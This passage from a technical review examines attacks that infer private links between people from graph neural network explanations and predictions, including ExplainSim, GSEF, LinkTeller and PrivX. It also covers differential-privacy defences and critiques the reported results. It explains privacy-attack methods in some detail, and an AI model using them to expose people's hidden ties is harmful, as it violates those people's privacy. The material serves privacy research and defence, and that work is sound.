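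Attackers may not have explanations for everyone. When Olatunji and Funke explained only 30% of the nodes, GSEF still scored 0.916 on Cora and 0.842 on Credit with Grad explanations, and ExplainSim scored 0.881 and 0.835. They drew the 30% only once per dataset, so chance may have affected these figures. More importantly, they tested only pairs in which both nodes had explanations. On average, a random 30% of people includes both ends of only about 9% of the ties, so the attack remains accurate for those ties but misses the rest.

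GSEF also depends on correct labels when the features are weak. If the attacker uses the model's predictions instead, GSEF's score with Grad explanations drops only from 0.948 to 0.927 on Cora, but it drops from 0.700 to 0.500 on Bitcoin, which is no better than guessing.

### Unfaithful explanations can leak the most

The choice of explainer matters as much as the choice of attack. The fidelity figures in this table are for Cora:

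| Explainer | Fidelity | ExplainSim, Cora | GSEF, Cora | ExplainSim, Bitcoin | GSEF, Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.23 | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.681 | 0.700 |
| Grad-Input | 0.19 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
| Zorro | 0.89 | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.427 | 0.537 |
| Zorro-S | 0.98 | 0.908 | 0.918 | 0.484 | 0.598 |
| GraphLIME | 0.19 | 0.505 | 0.730 | 0.504 | 0.542 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.537 | 0.762 | 0.551 | 0.590 |

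(Zorro-S is a version of Zorro that gives each feature a graded score instead of selecting it or leaving it out.)

Gradient explanations are among the least faithful and leak the most. Olatunji and Funke call this the worst case, because the recipient learns little about the model while an attacker learns a lot about the graph. Low fidelity does not cause the leak, though, since GraphLIME is just as unfaithful on Cora and the ExplainSim attack does no better than guessing when it uses GraphLIME's explanations.

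The derivation suggests why explanations can leak links even when their fidelity is low. Fidelity depends on whether the highlighted features preserve the prediction, while leakage depends on whether linked nodes get similar lists. Linked nodes' gradients tend to be similar because they add up terms from overlapping neighbourhoods, whether or not the result is a good guide to the prediction. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra, 2026), whose attack targets explanations with added noise, accordingly defines a separate "edge-fidelity" as the chance that a node's explanation is more similar to a linked node's than to a random unlinked node's.

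On Cora, GraphLIME and GNNExplainer explanations reveal little about which papers are linked, for opposite reasons. GraphLIME's are so short (their entropy is equivalent to about two of the 1,433 features) that even linked papers may have no highlighted word in common. GNNExplainer's scores are nearly uniform, so all its explanations look alike. With either explainer, GSEF does worse than comparing the features directly, which scores 0.799.

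Still, neither explainer is safe in general. ExplainSim reaches 0.703 on CiteSeer and 0.765 on Credit with GraphLIME, and 0.787 on Credit with GNNExplainer. Zorro poses a harder trade-off because its explanations are useful but still leak. A firm could keep a useful explainer and randomly alter its output, as Olatunji and Funke propose. However, *ReconXF* (2025) presents an attack that uses explanations to overcome noise in the features and labels.

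### What attackers can infer without any explanations

How much explanations add to the risk depends on what an attacker could learn without them. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that predictions alone can expose links. A GNN pools information from neighbours, so linked nodes tend to get similar class probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a social network hires a company to build a fake-account detector and sends the company predictions to help with debugging. The company could compare the predictions to find out who is connected.

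Eight attacks cover every combination of three things the attacker might have: the nodes' features, some of the real links, and a second dataset with its own graph to practise on. With none of these, comparing predictions gave an AUC of 0.959 on CiteSeer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. Knowing some of the real links helped most. With half of Cora's links to learn from, the attack scored 0.954 on the other half, and 0.964 if it also had the features. An attacker who practised on CiteSeer instead, and had only the predictions for Cora, scored 0.942.

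These scores are much closer to ExplainSim's 0.984 than Olatunji and Funke's baselines are. Their version of link stealing, which had the features but no real links or second dataset, scored 0.795 on Cora. The tests used different samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an attacker with some inside knowledge may gain little from explanations on a citation network. Revealing less of each prediction does little to protect the links. When He and colleagues released only the two highest class probabilities, the attack that knew half the links still scored 0.945 on Cora, down from 0.954.

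None of their eight datasets is a social network. *LinkThief* (2024) uses Twitch and Facebook data to examine similarity-based attacks and finds that they identify most tested links correctly but miss some because linked users can have quite different predictions.

GraphMI reconstructs a graph's edges from a known model, features and labels. It treats every possible edge as an adjustable number, runs the model on the features and a candidate graph, and adjusts the graph until the predictions match the labels. It also favours graphs with few edges and with similar features at both ends of each edge. According to *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a final step samples definite edges from the resulting probabilities.

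Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, point out that this approach assumes homophily, so it is likely to miss ties between fraudsters and honest accounts. Their attack, MC-GRA, searches for a graph that reproduces what the attacker has seen of the model's calculation, layer by layer if necessary. A variant favours edges between different classes, so a heterophilic payment network is not necessarily safe. They found that leakage depends on the combination of graph and model, and that averaging several leaked signals often adds little or even makes the attack worse.

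An attacker can also infer links by measuring how much one node's features influence another node's prediction. *GRID* (2025) classifies link-stealing attacks by whether they compare predictions or measure influence. In LinkTeller, an attack by Wu and colleagues, the attacker multiplies one node's features by slightly more than 1 and records how much every other node's prediction changes. The attacker repeats this for each node, ranks the pairs by the size of the change, and guesses that the top pairs are linked. The attacker must estimate how many links there are and be able to submit altered features. The product department could submit them, but a customer like Ana can't.

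In the ring, raising Ben's 18 disputed payments by 1% adds 0.04 to the scores of Ana and Dev, who are linked to him, and 0.02 to those of Carla and Elif, who are not. Dividing 0.04 by 1% gives 4, which is Ben's contribution to Ana's score according to Grad-Input. LinkTeller thus recovers through queries what a Grad-Input explanation covering everyone's features would show directly. But influence depends on features as well as ties. Raising Carla's 3 disputed payments by 1% adds less than 0.007 to Ana's score, so the ranking would put the unlinked pair Ben and Elif above the linked pair Carla and Ana.

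Wu and colleagues prove that in a k-layer graph convolutional network, nodes more than k steps apart have no influence on each other, so an attacker can rule out many pairs. They acknowledge that linked pairs aren't guaranteed to have the greatest influence on each other, though in practice they usually do. They tested their attack on all pairs among 500 randomly chosen people in a network of Russian Twitch users, where links are mutual friendships. When the attacker knew roughly how many friendships there were, 72% of the guesses were right and the attack found 79% of the friendships. The link-stealing methods they compared it with were right about 1% of the time or less. When the attacker guessed a quarter as many pairs, 95% of the guesses were right, but the attack found only 26% of the friendships.

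This result is better evidence of a danger to people than the Cora results, because it comes from a social network and includes every pair. It also shows that withholding explanations would not be enough to protect ties. Success varied, however, and on a graph of Flickr images only about 15% of guesses about well-connected nodes were right, even when the attacker guessed a quarter as many pairs as there were links. LinkTeller is also easier to notice than ExplainSim, because it has to query the same nodes repeatedly with small changes, while ExplainSim can work with explanations that the firm has already released.

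### What a high AUC means when ties are rare

In the full Cora dataset, only about 0.15% of pairs are linked, compared with half in the tests by Olatunji and Funke. Consider an attack that finds 90% of the ties and raises a false alarm for 5% of unlinked pairs:

| | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the full graph | 5,429 | 3,659,849 |
| Accused of having a tie | 4,886 | 182,992 |

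On the full graph, only 2.6% of the inferred ties are real, whereas 95% would be in a balanced test. For half of them to be real on the full graph, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.13%.

These error rates are assumed, but He and colleagues report measured ones for CiteSeer. They used a clustering method to choose the cut-off for the attack that uses only predictions. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, the attack found 99% of the linked pairs, and 79% of the pairs it flagged were linked, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 27%. In the full CiteSeer graph, only about one pair in 1,200 is linked, so with the same cut-off, only about 0.3% of the flagged pairs would be linked.

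AUC does not show how many of the ties an attacker infers would be false, because it is insensitive to the balance between linked and unlinked pairs, a property that He et al. mention as an advantage. An AUC of 0.984 means that on average 1.6% of unlinked pairs rank above a true tie. On the full Cora graph, that is more than 58,000 pairs. A group of true ties may still rank at the very top, where an attacker could pick them out with confidence. Only precision at the top of the full ranking would show whether such a group exists, and Olatunji and Funke do not report it. They do note that a real attacker would have to choose a cut-off, and might need domain knowledge or extra data to do so.

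*Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) makes the same criticism of research on link prediction for ordinary purposes. It calls balanced tests the easiest and least realistic, and describes true links in a sparse graph as "needles in a haystack".

Random unlinked pairs are also too easy to recognise, because most random pairs of papers are far apart in the graph and often cover different topics. *GNNBleed* (2023) instead tests attacks on nodes two steps apart, because it is hard to tell a friend from a friend of a friend. In the ring, for example, friends of friends share part of their explanations. *VertexSerum* (2023) finds that an attack comparing predictions separates linked from unlinked pairs well overall but poorly within a class, and proposes measuring AUC within each class.

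An attacker who knew only the classes of Cora's papers, and guessed that papers in the same class are linked, would have an AUC of about 0.83. This estimate uses the homophily of 0.81 given by Sahoo and colleagues and assumes that the seven classes are equally large, so that one in seven random unlinked pairs shares a class. GraphMI's AUC of 0.856 is only slightly higher. ExplainSim's 0.984 is well above it, so gradient explanations must contain more than the class, but nobody can tell from that figure whether they distinguish friends from friends of friends.

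### When an unreliable guess can still harm someone

An attacker rarely starts with every possible pair. The assumed attack is 18 times as likely to accuse a linked pair as an unlinked one (90% against 5%), so an accusation multiplies the odds of a tie by 18:

| Chance of a tie before the attack | Chance after an accusation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 675 (random pair in Cora) | 2.6% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

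Suppose a company knows that one of ten employees has been talking to a journalist, and each is equally likely. If the attack accuses one of them, the chance that this employee is the one rises from 10% to 67%. That may be enough for the company to act, although it would be wrong a third of the time. If the company already had good reason to suspect that employee, the accusation could make it nearly certain.

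That calculation probably overstates the attack's accuracy, because colleagues share many contacts and are harder to tell apart than random pairs. If the false-alarm rate among the ten were 30%, an accusation would only triple the odds, raising the chance to 25%. A short list of suspects makes each accusation more credible from the start, but it can also make the attack less accurate.

A weak attack can also narrow the search for hidden ties. On Cora, the attack flags 5% of all pairs, and these contain 90% of the ties. Someone with a second source, such as public photographs or a leaked contact list, would have far fewer pairs to check.

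False accusations also do harm. If a business partner used such an attack to avoid anyone connected to Ben, most of the people the partner turned away might never have met him. They would have little chance to correct the mistake, since the explanations behind it would not mention Ben.

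## Adding noise as a protection, and attacks that survive it

A firm that wants to keep ties secret can randomise some of the features and labels it releases, or it can add noise to the explanations. Noise on the features and labels makes an attacker's other information less reliable but leaves the explanations exact. Adding noise to the explanations reduces what they reveal about ties, but it also makes the explanation Ana gets for her own flag less accurate.

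### Noise on features and labels

*ReconXF* describes a social media platform that uses a GNN to find people who spread misinformation and lets outside researchers audit it. The platform gives the researchers exact feature explanations to keep them useful, but adds noise to the features and labels it shares. It does not share the model or any edges. An attacker among the researchers wants to learn who interacts with whom.

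The attack adapts GSEF, which searches for the graph that best fits all the available data, and adds three steps to cope with the noise:

1. The platform has replaced each person's features with randomised bits. The attacker knows how this distorts the values on average, and corrects for it.
2. The attacker combines each node's features with those of nodes up to h steps away in the guessed graph. If the guess is roughly right, many of the random errors cancel out.
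3. The platform has also changed some labels at random. The attack makes the same kind of random changes to its own predicted labels before comparing the two, so that no single wrong label has much influence on the guessed graph.

A simpler version, ReconX, ignores the features and uses only the explanations and the noisy labels.

The main tests use ε = 0.01 for both features and labels, which is extremely strong protection. Cora has seven classes, so a random label is right 14.3% of the time. At ε = 0.01, the usual method of randomising labels keeps the true label 14.4% of the time. The table shows AUC scores. Its last column repeats Olatunji and colleagues' results for ExplainSim, which compares explanations without using features or labels, so noise on them does not affect it.

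| Dataset and explainer | GSEF, exact data | GSEF, noisy data | ReconXF, noisy data | ReconX, noisy data | ExplainSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Grad | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| CiteSeer, Grad | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.982 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| PubMed, Grad | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.987 |
| Bitcoin, Grad | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.600 | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Cora, GraphLIME | 0.730 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.562 | 0.505 |

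Noise defeats some existing attacks but not all of them, although *ReconXF* concludes that they fail on noisy data. SLAPS, which uses no explanations, falls from 0.720 to 0.525 on Cora, and GSEF with GraphLIME also fails. With gradient explanations, however, GSEF performs almost as well on the citation networks as it did without noise, because most of its information already came from the explanations.

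The denoising steps probably contribute little to the new attack's results. On Cora and CiteSeer, it does better with noisy data than GSEF does with exact data, so it must have some advantage other than recovering what the noise destroyed. ReconX also beats ReconXF on Cora and PubMed, which suggests that the "denoised" features sometimes hurt performance. ExplainSim, which the paper dismisses as insufficient without reporting a test, has the highest score on every dataset with Grad. The two sets of tests used different samples, but the gap on PubMed is very large.

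None of this breaks the differential privacy of the features and labels, but that guarantee doesn't cover ties. If a platform adds noise to everything except the explanations, an attacker can still use the explanations to infer ties without needing the protected data.

### Randomly flipping the bits of an explanation

Olatunji and colleagues propose adding the noise to the explanation. Their method is for explainers such as Zorro, which give each feature a 1 if it matters and a 0 if it doesn't. The firm changes each bit at random:

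P( 1 stays 1 ) = e^ε / ( e^ε + 1 )

P( 0 becomes 1 ) = 1 / ( e^ε + 1 )

This is called randomised response. Ana's explanation would be 1 for disputed payments and 0 for account age. At ε = 1, each bit has a 73% chance of staying the same, so the firm would release her true explanation just over half the time.

The ε in these formulas applies to a single bit. Removing the tie between Ana and Ben might change every bit of Ana's explanation, and each changed bit can make the released explanation up to e^ε times as likely under one graph as under the other. The factors multiply, so for d features

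P( explanation | with the tie ) / P( explanation | without it ) ≤ e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(dε)

The privacy budget for one explanation is therefore d times ε. With Cora's 1,433 features, ε = 0.0001 per bit gives a budget of 0.14, which is strong protection. At ε = 1 per bit, the budget is 1,433, and the guarantee is worthless because e^1433 has 623 digits. For a total budget of 1, the firm would have to set ε to about 0.0007 per bit.

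Even the privacy budget of 0.14 covers only one person's explanation, whereas ExplainSim compares many. If the firm trained its model on the tie, the tie could have affected all 2,708 explanations. Under the basic accounting rule, the worst-case budget for releasing them all is 388.

In practice, noise at ε = 0.0001 made the ExplainSim attack little better than guessing on Cora, reducing its AUC from 0.87 to 0.56. Fidelity fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, and Olatunji and colleagues report that the noisy explanations kept 74.68% of the original 1s.

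These figures make the explanations sound more useful than they are. The entropy of the mask rose from 1.83 to 5.91, equivalent to going from 6 highlighted words to about 369. At most 5 of those 369 words come from the original explanation, and the reader can't tell which. Fidelity stays high because the test holds all the highlighted words fixed, including the random ones, and so preserves about a quarter of the paper's features. Fidelity is lower (0.81) at ε = 1, where there is less noise, presumably because the mask highlights fewer words. Olatunji and colleagues do say that studies of particular applications are needed to judge usefulness.

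### The reported results do not fit the published formula

At ε = 0.0001 the formula is practically a coin toss, so it should keep 50% of the 1s rather than 74.68% and highlight about 717 words rather than 369.

The results fit another rule much better: keep each bit with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise replace it with a new random bit that is 1 with probability 1 − p. At very small ε, a 1 then survives half the time because the firm keeps it, and another quarter of the time because the replacement also happens to be 1. These are the predictions of the two rules for Cora, next to the reported results:

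| ε per bit | 1s kept: formula | 1s kept: other rule | 1s kept: reported | Words highlighted: formula | Words highlighted: other rule | Words highlighted: reported (from entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 74.68% | 717 | 361 | 369 |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 76.0% | 76.45% | 576 | 235 | 242 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 80.10% | 388 | 108 | 113 |

The same rule fits the results for CoraML at the smallest ε. The instructions that Olatunji and colleagues published with their code use a defence numbered 5, which suggests that they tried several, but don't state its rule. The mismatch is clear, but the explanation for it is an inference.

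If the experiments did use this other rule, the guarantee they tested is far weaker than a budget of 0.14 implies. Under that rule, a released 1 is three times as likely if the true bit is 1 (75%) as if it is 0 (25%), however small ε is. The budget is then ln 3, or about 1.1, per bit, and 1,574 in total for an explanation with 1,433 bits.

ExplainSim would still fail, because the random 1s far outnumber the real ones. Two noisy masks share about 90 highlighted words by chance, and this number typically varies by about 9. Each word that the two original masks share adds only a quarter of a word to the expected overlap.

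A better-informed attacker could do much more. Someone who knows the model and the whole graph except for one tie can calculate the explanation with and without that tie. If the two versions differ in ten bits, on average 7.5 of the released bits will point to the right answer and 2.5 to the wrong one. Each bit shifts the odds by a factor of 3, so the average surplus of five correct bits gives the attacker odds of about 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Under the published formula, the same ten bits would reveal practically nothing. A low AUC against one attack therefore can't replace a correct privacy guarantee.

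The defence also has a gap for gradient explanations, which leak more than Zorro's but consist of continuous numbers rather than bits. Olatunji and colleagues suggest tossing a coin for each number, keeping it on heads and replacing it with a random one on tails. They report no tests of this version. It has no finite ε, because a number left unchanged may be possible under only one of the two graphs.

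### Gaussian noise and the PrivX attack

The standard way to protect continuous numbers is to add random noise from a bell curve, known as Gaussian noise. Sahoo and colleagues attack explanations protected in this way. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = √( 2 · ln(1.25/δ) ) · Δ / ε

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and Δ, the sensitivity, is the furthest that changing one record can move an explanation. With their choice of δ = 0.00001, this becomes σ = 4.84 · Δ/ε. The firm adds noise of this size to every number in the explanation.

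The table also shows the highest AUC an attacker could reach while the guarantee holds. This limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if the attacker knows everything except whether one tie exists and δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | Noise σ | Highest AUC permitted for one tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4 Δ | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 Δ | 0.622 |
| 1 | 4.8 Δ | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.97 Δ | 0.993 |
| 8 | 0.61 Δ | 0.9997 |

At ε = 5, the guarantee permits almost perfect inference, so an attack can succeed without violating differential privacy. Such an attack tests whether the large gap that the guarantee leaves in theory matters in practice.

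The usual proof of the noise formula assumes that ε is below 1, while four of the seven settings that Sahoo and colleagues tested are above it. This turns out not to undermine their main results. The exact failure probability of Gaussian noise is

δ = Φ( Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ ) − e^ε · Φ( −Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value falls below x. With the noise from their formula, this gives about 0.0000013 at ε = 5 and 0.000008 at ε = 8, both within the promised 0.00001. At ε = 16 it gives 0.00034, about 34 times too high, so that setting does not provide the stated guarantee.

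More seriously, Sahoo and colleagues never report Δ or say whether the record it refers to is a tie, a person or something else. Without this information, nobody can tell how much noise they added or what it was supposed to protect.

Their attack, PrivX, published in May 2026, uses a diffusion model. Image generators use the same technique. In training, one adds Gaussian noise to real examples in many small steps, and a neural network called a denoiser learns to undo them. After t steps, an example z₀ has become

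z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Here the example is a table of edges, with one number for every pair of nodes. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker estimates σ, either from the announced ε or from how widely the released numbers vary.
2. The attacker finds the step t at which the diffusion noise, 1 − ᾱ_t, is closest to σ².
3. PrivX fills a table of edges with random numbers.
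4. The denoiser looks at the table and the noisy explanations, estimates which part of the table is noise, and removes some of it. PrivX adds a little fresh randomness and repeats this for each step down to 1.
5. PrivX converts the final numbers into probabilities and guesses an edge wherever the probability is above 0.5.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the privacy noise as a single step of the diffusion process, which the denoiser then reverses. But the privacy noise is added to the explanations, while PrivX removes noise from a table of edges that started out random. In effect, PrivX is a neural network that has learned to predict edges from noisy explanations. The size of the privacy noise only determines how many denoising steps PrivX takes, and misjudging it has little effect. When the attacker's estimate of ε was off by 100%, average precision with GNNExplainer on Cora fell only from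 0.775 to 0.740.

### Results, and a comparison without explanations

Sahoo and colleagues tested four explainers and two main types of GNN. Besides the graph convolutional network, they used GraphSAGE, which averages the neighbours' numbers and combines the result with the node's own. They also ran the same attack on noisy features instead of noisy explanations, and call this version PrivF. It needs no explanation and no target model, so it indicates how much an attacker could recover anyway. The table gives the best AUC for each attack at ε = 5:

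| Dataset | Homophily | ExplainSim | PrivX | PrivF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.534 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.547 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 0.522 | 0.745 | 0.759 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.65 | 0.514 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.518 | 0.800 | 0.821 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.532 | 0.819 | 0.863 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.511 | 0.622 | 0.606 |

PrivX exceeds 0.7 on five of the seven datasets when only the best of eight combinations of explainer and model is counted for each dataset. Across all 56 combinations, it exceeds 0.7 in 22. Four of the graphs contain citations and the other three link Wikipedia pages, films and products, so none records ties between people.

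The noise does stop the simplest attack, ExplainSim, which did well with exact gradient explanations but is close to guessing here on every dataset. More noise also stops PrivX. At ε = 0.1, its average precision is only slightly above 0.52 on Cora and IMDB, the two datasets for which Sahoo and colleagues show the whole range of ε values. They recommend an ε of at most 0.5 but acknowledge that values this low make the explanations useless.

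PrivF does better than PrivX on five datasets, even though its score is the best of only two results and PrivX's is the best of eight. This contradicts the paper's statement that explanations add to the leak on Cora and CiteSeer. In the graph convolutional network results alone, PrivX does slightly better on Cora (0.836 against 0.826) but not on CiteSeer.

So most of what PrivX recovers may come from patterns that the features also reveal, such as that papers on the same topic tend to cite each other. Its score of 0.836 on Cora is about what an attacker could achieve by knowing only the papers' classes. That comparison is rough, because PrivX works on small groups of nearby papers, where a shared class is a weaker clue.

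PrivF is also an imperfect control. The noise added to the features depends on the features' sensitivity, which Sahoo and colleagues also do not report, so one attack may have had less noisy data than the other. They also give separate PrivF results for the two types of GNN, although PrivF is supposed to involve no GNN. The results differ widely on Chameleon (0.636 and 0.821), possibly because the model type also affects the attacker's own network, but the paper does not explain the difference.

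If PrivF's results hold up, they matter most to a firm like the one in the example by Olatunji and colleagues, whose product department already has everyone's exact features. Noisy explanations would add little to what that department knows, but they would still be a real leak to someone who didn't have the features.

### What the denoiser had already seen

The denoiser learns by comparing its guesses with real edges, so an attacker needs graphs whose edges they already know. Sahoo and colleagues don't say outright where those graphs came from, but their appendix describes cutting subgraphs of 32 to 128 nodes out of each dataset and using between 20% and 80% of them for training. The denoiser therefore appears to have learned from parts of the same graph it was later used to attack.

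That would give PrivX a considerable advantage that the paper leaves out of its formal list of what the attacker knows. ExplainSim receives no edges, so the comparison between the two is unfair. Known edges were also the most useful information in the link-stealing attacks of He and colleagues.

The training and test data may overlap. Sahoo and colleagues removed duplicate subgraphs, but two subgraphs can differ by a single node and share all their other links. The poor results at ε = 0.1 show that the denoiser cannot simply output memorised links. It might, however, use a moderately noisy explanation to identify a node and then output the links it memorised for that node.

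An insider who knows part of the network could mount such an attack, as could a partner who received some of the ties under an earlier agreement. An attacker who knows none of the ties would have to train on a different graph. Training a denoiser on CiteSeer and testing it on Cora would show whether such an attacker could exploit noisy explanations.

PrivX can still work when the attacker sees only some of the explanations. With GNNExplainer on Cora, its average precision was 0.673 with a quarter of the explanations and 0.775 with all of them. On Amazon-ratings, it was slightly higher with a quarter (0.640) than with all (0.621). Sahoo and colleagues offer a theory for the higher score, but the difference is no larger than the variation they report between repeated runs of their main experiments.

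### Which explainer leaks most under noise

Sahoo and colleagues advise firms with homophilic graphs to use gradient explanations, because they find that GNNExplainer and GraphLIME leak more. Without noise, the order was the opposite. These are AUC scores for Cora:

| Explainer | ExplainSim, no noise | PrivX at ε = 5, graph convolutional network | PrivX at ε = 5, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.984 | 0.736 | 0.670 |
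| Grad-Input | 0.984 | 0.706 | 0.652 |
| GraphLIME | 0.505 | 0.717 | 0.705 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.537 | 0.836 | 0.774 |

The new ranking is less consistent than the paper claims. The paper reports that GNNExplainer and GraphLIME leak more than either gradient method on every homophilic dataset. But with the graph convolutional network, GraphLIME leaks less than Grad on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed; on CiteSeer, GraphLIME scores 0.665 and Grad scores 0.801. With GraphSAGE, the explainers differ by only 0.02 on CiteSeer and 0.008 on ogbn-arxiv, within the reported variation between runs.

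On IMDB with the graph convolutional network, the attack scores 0.819 with Grad and 0.483 with GNNExplainer, so the choice of explainer determines whether the attack works at all in this case. This conflicts with the paper's claim that explainer choice has little effect on heterophilic graphs.

GraphSAGE leaks less than the graph convolutional network with all four explainers on Cora and with three of them on CiteSeer, contrary to the paper's claim that it always leaks more. The largest difference is for GNNExplainer on CiteSeer, where the graph convolutional network scores 0.897 and GraphSAGE 0.685.

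Sahoo and colleagues attribute their ranking to GNNExplainer and GraphLIME averaging over many neighbours, which they say reduces the effect of the noise, while a gradient depends only on the node itself. Neither part of this argument is convincing. The firm adds the noise after the explainer has finished, so averaging inside the explainer cannot reduce it. And in a graph convolutional network, a node's gradient also includes terms from its neighbours.

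Using GNNExplainer's masks for Cora, the GSEF attack scored at most 0.762 without noise, while the later attack scored 0.836 with noise. Noise cannot add information about ties to an explanation, so the increase must come from something else that changed between the two studies. The most likely cause is the later attacker's network, which was apparently trained on real links. The explained models also differ, with three layers instead of two and 256 hidden units instead of 32.

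The scale of the explanations may also matter. GNNExplainer's scores always lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can be much smaller or larger. If Sahoo and colleagues used the same Δ for every explainer, they added the same amount of noise to each, which would obscure explanations with small values and barely affect those with large values. The ranking would then depend on the explanations' scale as much as on their content.

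The same uncertainty affects their comparison of types of noise. They find that Laplace noise helps the attacker by 1 to 3 percentage points compared with Gaussian noise, and attribute this to its sharper peak and heavier tails. But for equal Δ, their formulas give Laplace noise a standard deviation of 1.41 · Δ/ε, less than a third of the Gaussian 4.84 · Δ/ε. A correct calculation for Laplace noise would measure Δ by adding up the changes in all the features, which could make Δ up to 38 times as large on Cora.

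For a firm choosing an explainer, the noise-free ranking is better supported. Olatunji and colleagues and *ReconXF* both found that exact gradient explanations leak far more than GraphLIME's on Cora, and the attacker needs no known ties to exploit them. A firm that switched to gradients because of the PrivX results, but added too little noise, would be releasing the explanations that are easiest to attack.

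## Counterfactual explanations with a proven privacy guarantee

A counterfactual is useful to Ana because it identifies the tie to cut, but identifying that tie also discloses private information. Noise can hide the tie, as it can with feature explanations, but errors matter more here because even a small one means the counterfactual identifies the wrong person. A list of feature scores may still be informative when it is slightly wrong.

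Yao and Zhao examine two obvious places to add the noise and find problems with both. They propose a third method with a proven privacy guarantee, which covers only the social ties.

### Adding noise before explaining

The firm could add noise to its table of links and then run an ordinary explainer on the result. One privacy budget would then cover any number of explanations, because differential privacy allows unlimited further processing of a protected output (see, for example, *N2E*, 2025). But the model would make its predictions from the wrong graph. If the noise removed Ana's tie to Ben, the model would no longer flag her, and the explainer would look for a change that gets her flagged.

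Yao and Zhao report that noise with a budget of about 7 changed the model's prediction for 60% to 92% of the targets, and that 23% to 37% of the suggested changes worked on the noisy graph but not on the real one. Targets whose two most likely classes are nearly tied are especially easy to push into another class, and they are also the people most likely to benefit from advice.

These ranges leave out the mildest noise in the paper's results. Randomised response, which flips a few entries in the table of links, changed the prediction for only 6% of ordinary targets on Cora and 19% on CiteSeer. Gaussian noise is far more destructive because it alters every entry. With δ at 0.00001, its standard deviation would be about 0.95, on a scale where a real link counts as 1. Even after the method limits values to between 0 and 1, an average paper in Cora would have false links with the combined weight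 of about 830 real ones, compared with the four or so real links it has. By the usual formula, randomised response at the same budget would add about two false links per paper.

### Adding noise after explaining

The firm could instead explain the true prediction and then add noise to the explanation. Explainers like the one by Lucic and colleagues learn a number for each tie that determines whether the tie is deleted. The standard approach adds Gaussian noise to these numbers, assuming that one tie can change each number by at most 1. This gives a privacy budget of 7.2 per number.

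But the firm releases all the numbers, and the assumption is also false. Yao and Zhao ran the explainer on 1,500 pairs of graphs that differed by one edge. In 8% to 9% of the pairs, the search reached a very different solution. On Cora, the number for the removed edge changed by up to 10.3, and the whole list moved by a distance of up to 104.6. Multiplying that distance by 7.2 gives a budget of 753 for the full release. The paper reports budgets of 573 to 753 for Cora and 256 for CiteSeer.

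Even these figures are too low, because budgets for Gaussian noise do not scale up in this simple way. With δ at 0.00001, the exact formula gives a worst-case budget above 12,000 on Cora, though the guarantee is worthless under either calculation.

The best possible attack had a mean AUC of only 0.54, because removing the edge usually did not change the explanation. This average alone would have hidden the worst pairs, in which the number for the removed edge revealed it completely, with an AUC of 1.0.

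### How PrivCFS chooses a suggestion

Yao and Zhao's own method, PrivCFS (Private CounterFactual Selection), avoids adding noise to either the graph or the explanation. It chooses at random from a fixed list, and favours suggestions that work:

1. The firm draws up the list from public information. It takes up to 12 of Ana's ties from a public snapshot of the graph, and up to 12 of her features. Every combination of at most two ties and three features is a candidate, and so is "no suggestion".
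2. The firm tries out each candidate on the real graph. If a tie in the snapshot no longer exists, deleting it has no effect, but the candidate stays on the list. The list therefore reveals nothing about the current ties.
3. Each candidate S gets a score u(S) between 0 and 1.
4. The firm draws one candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, and releases it.

A candidate that changes the prediction scores

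u(S) = 0.7 + 0.2 · (1 − s/5) + 0.1 · r

where s is the number of ties and features it removes and r is the share of its ties that really exist. A candidate that does not change the prediction scores 0, and "no suggestion" scores 0.2. The probability of releasing S is

P(S) = e^(ε·u(S)/2) / Σ e^(ε·u(S′)/2)

where the sum covers every candidate S′ on the list. This rule is called the exponential mechanism.

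Suppose the snapshot shows Ana's ties to Ben and Carla, and the list has only three candidates. Cutting the tie to Ben clears her, so it scores 0.7 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.96:

| Suggestion | Score | Probability at ε = 1 | Probability at ε = 8 | Probability at ε = 8 if Ana and Ben were not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tie to Ben | 0.96 | 43% | 94% | 24% |
| Cut the tie to Carla | 0 | 27% | 2% | 24% |
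| No suggestion | 0.2 | 30% | 4% | 53% |

In the last column, the model does not flag Ana, and neither deletion changes that. The firm might still suggest cutting the tie to Ben, so the suggestion does not prove that the tie exists.

The proof is short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so adding or removing one tie changes any score by at most 1. That changes the top of the fraction by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Every term in the sum at the bottom also changes by at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum. Together, the two changes can alter the probability of a suggestion by at most

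e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε

which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. It applies to the complete suggestion, and it holds however erratically the model reacts to a missing tie.

### How much an attacker can infer

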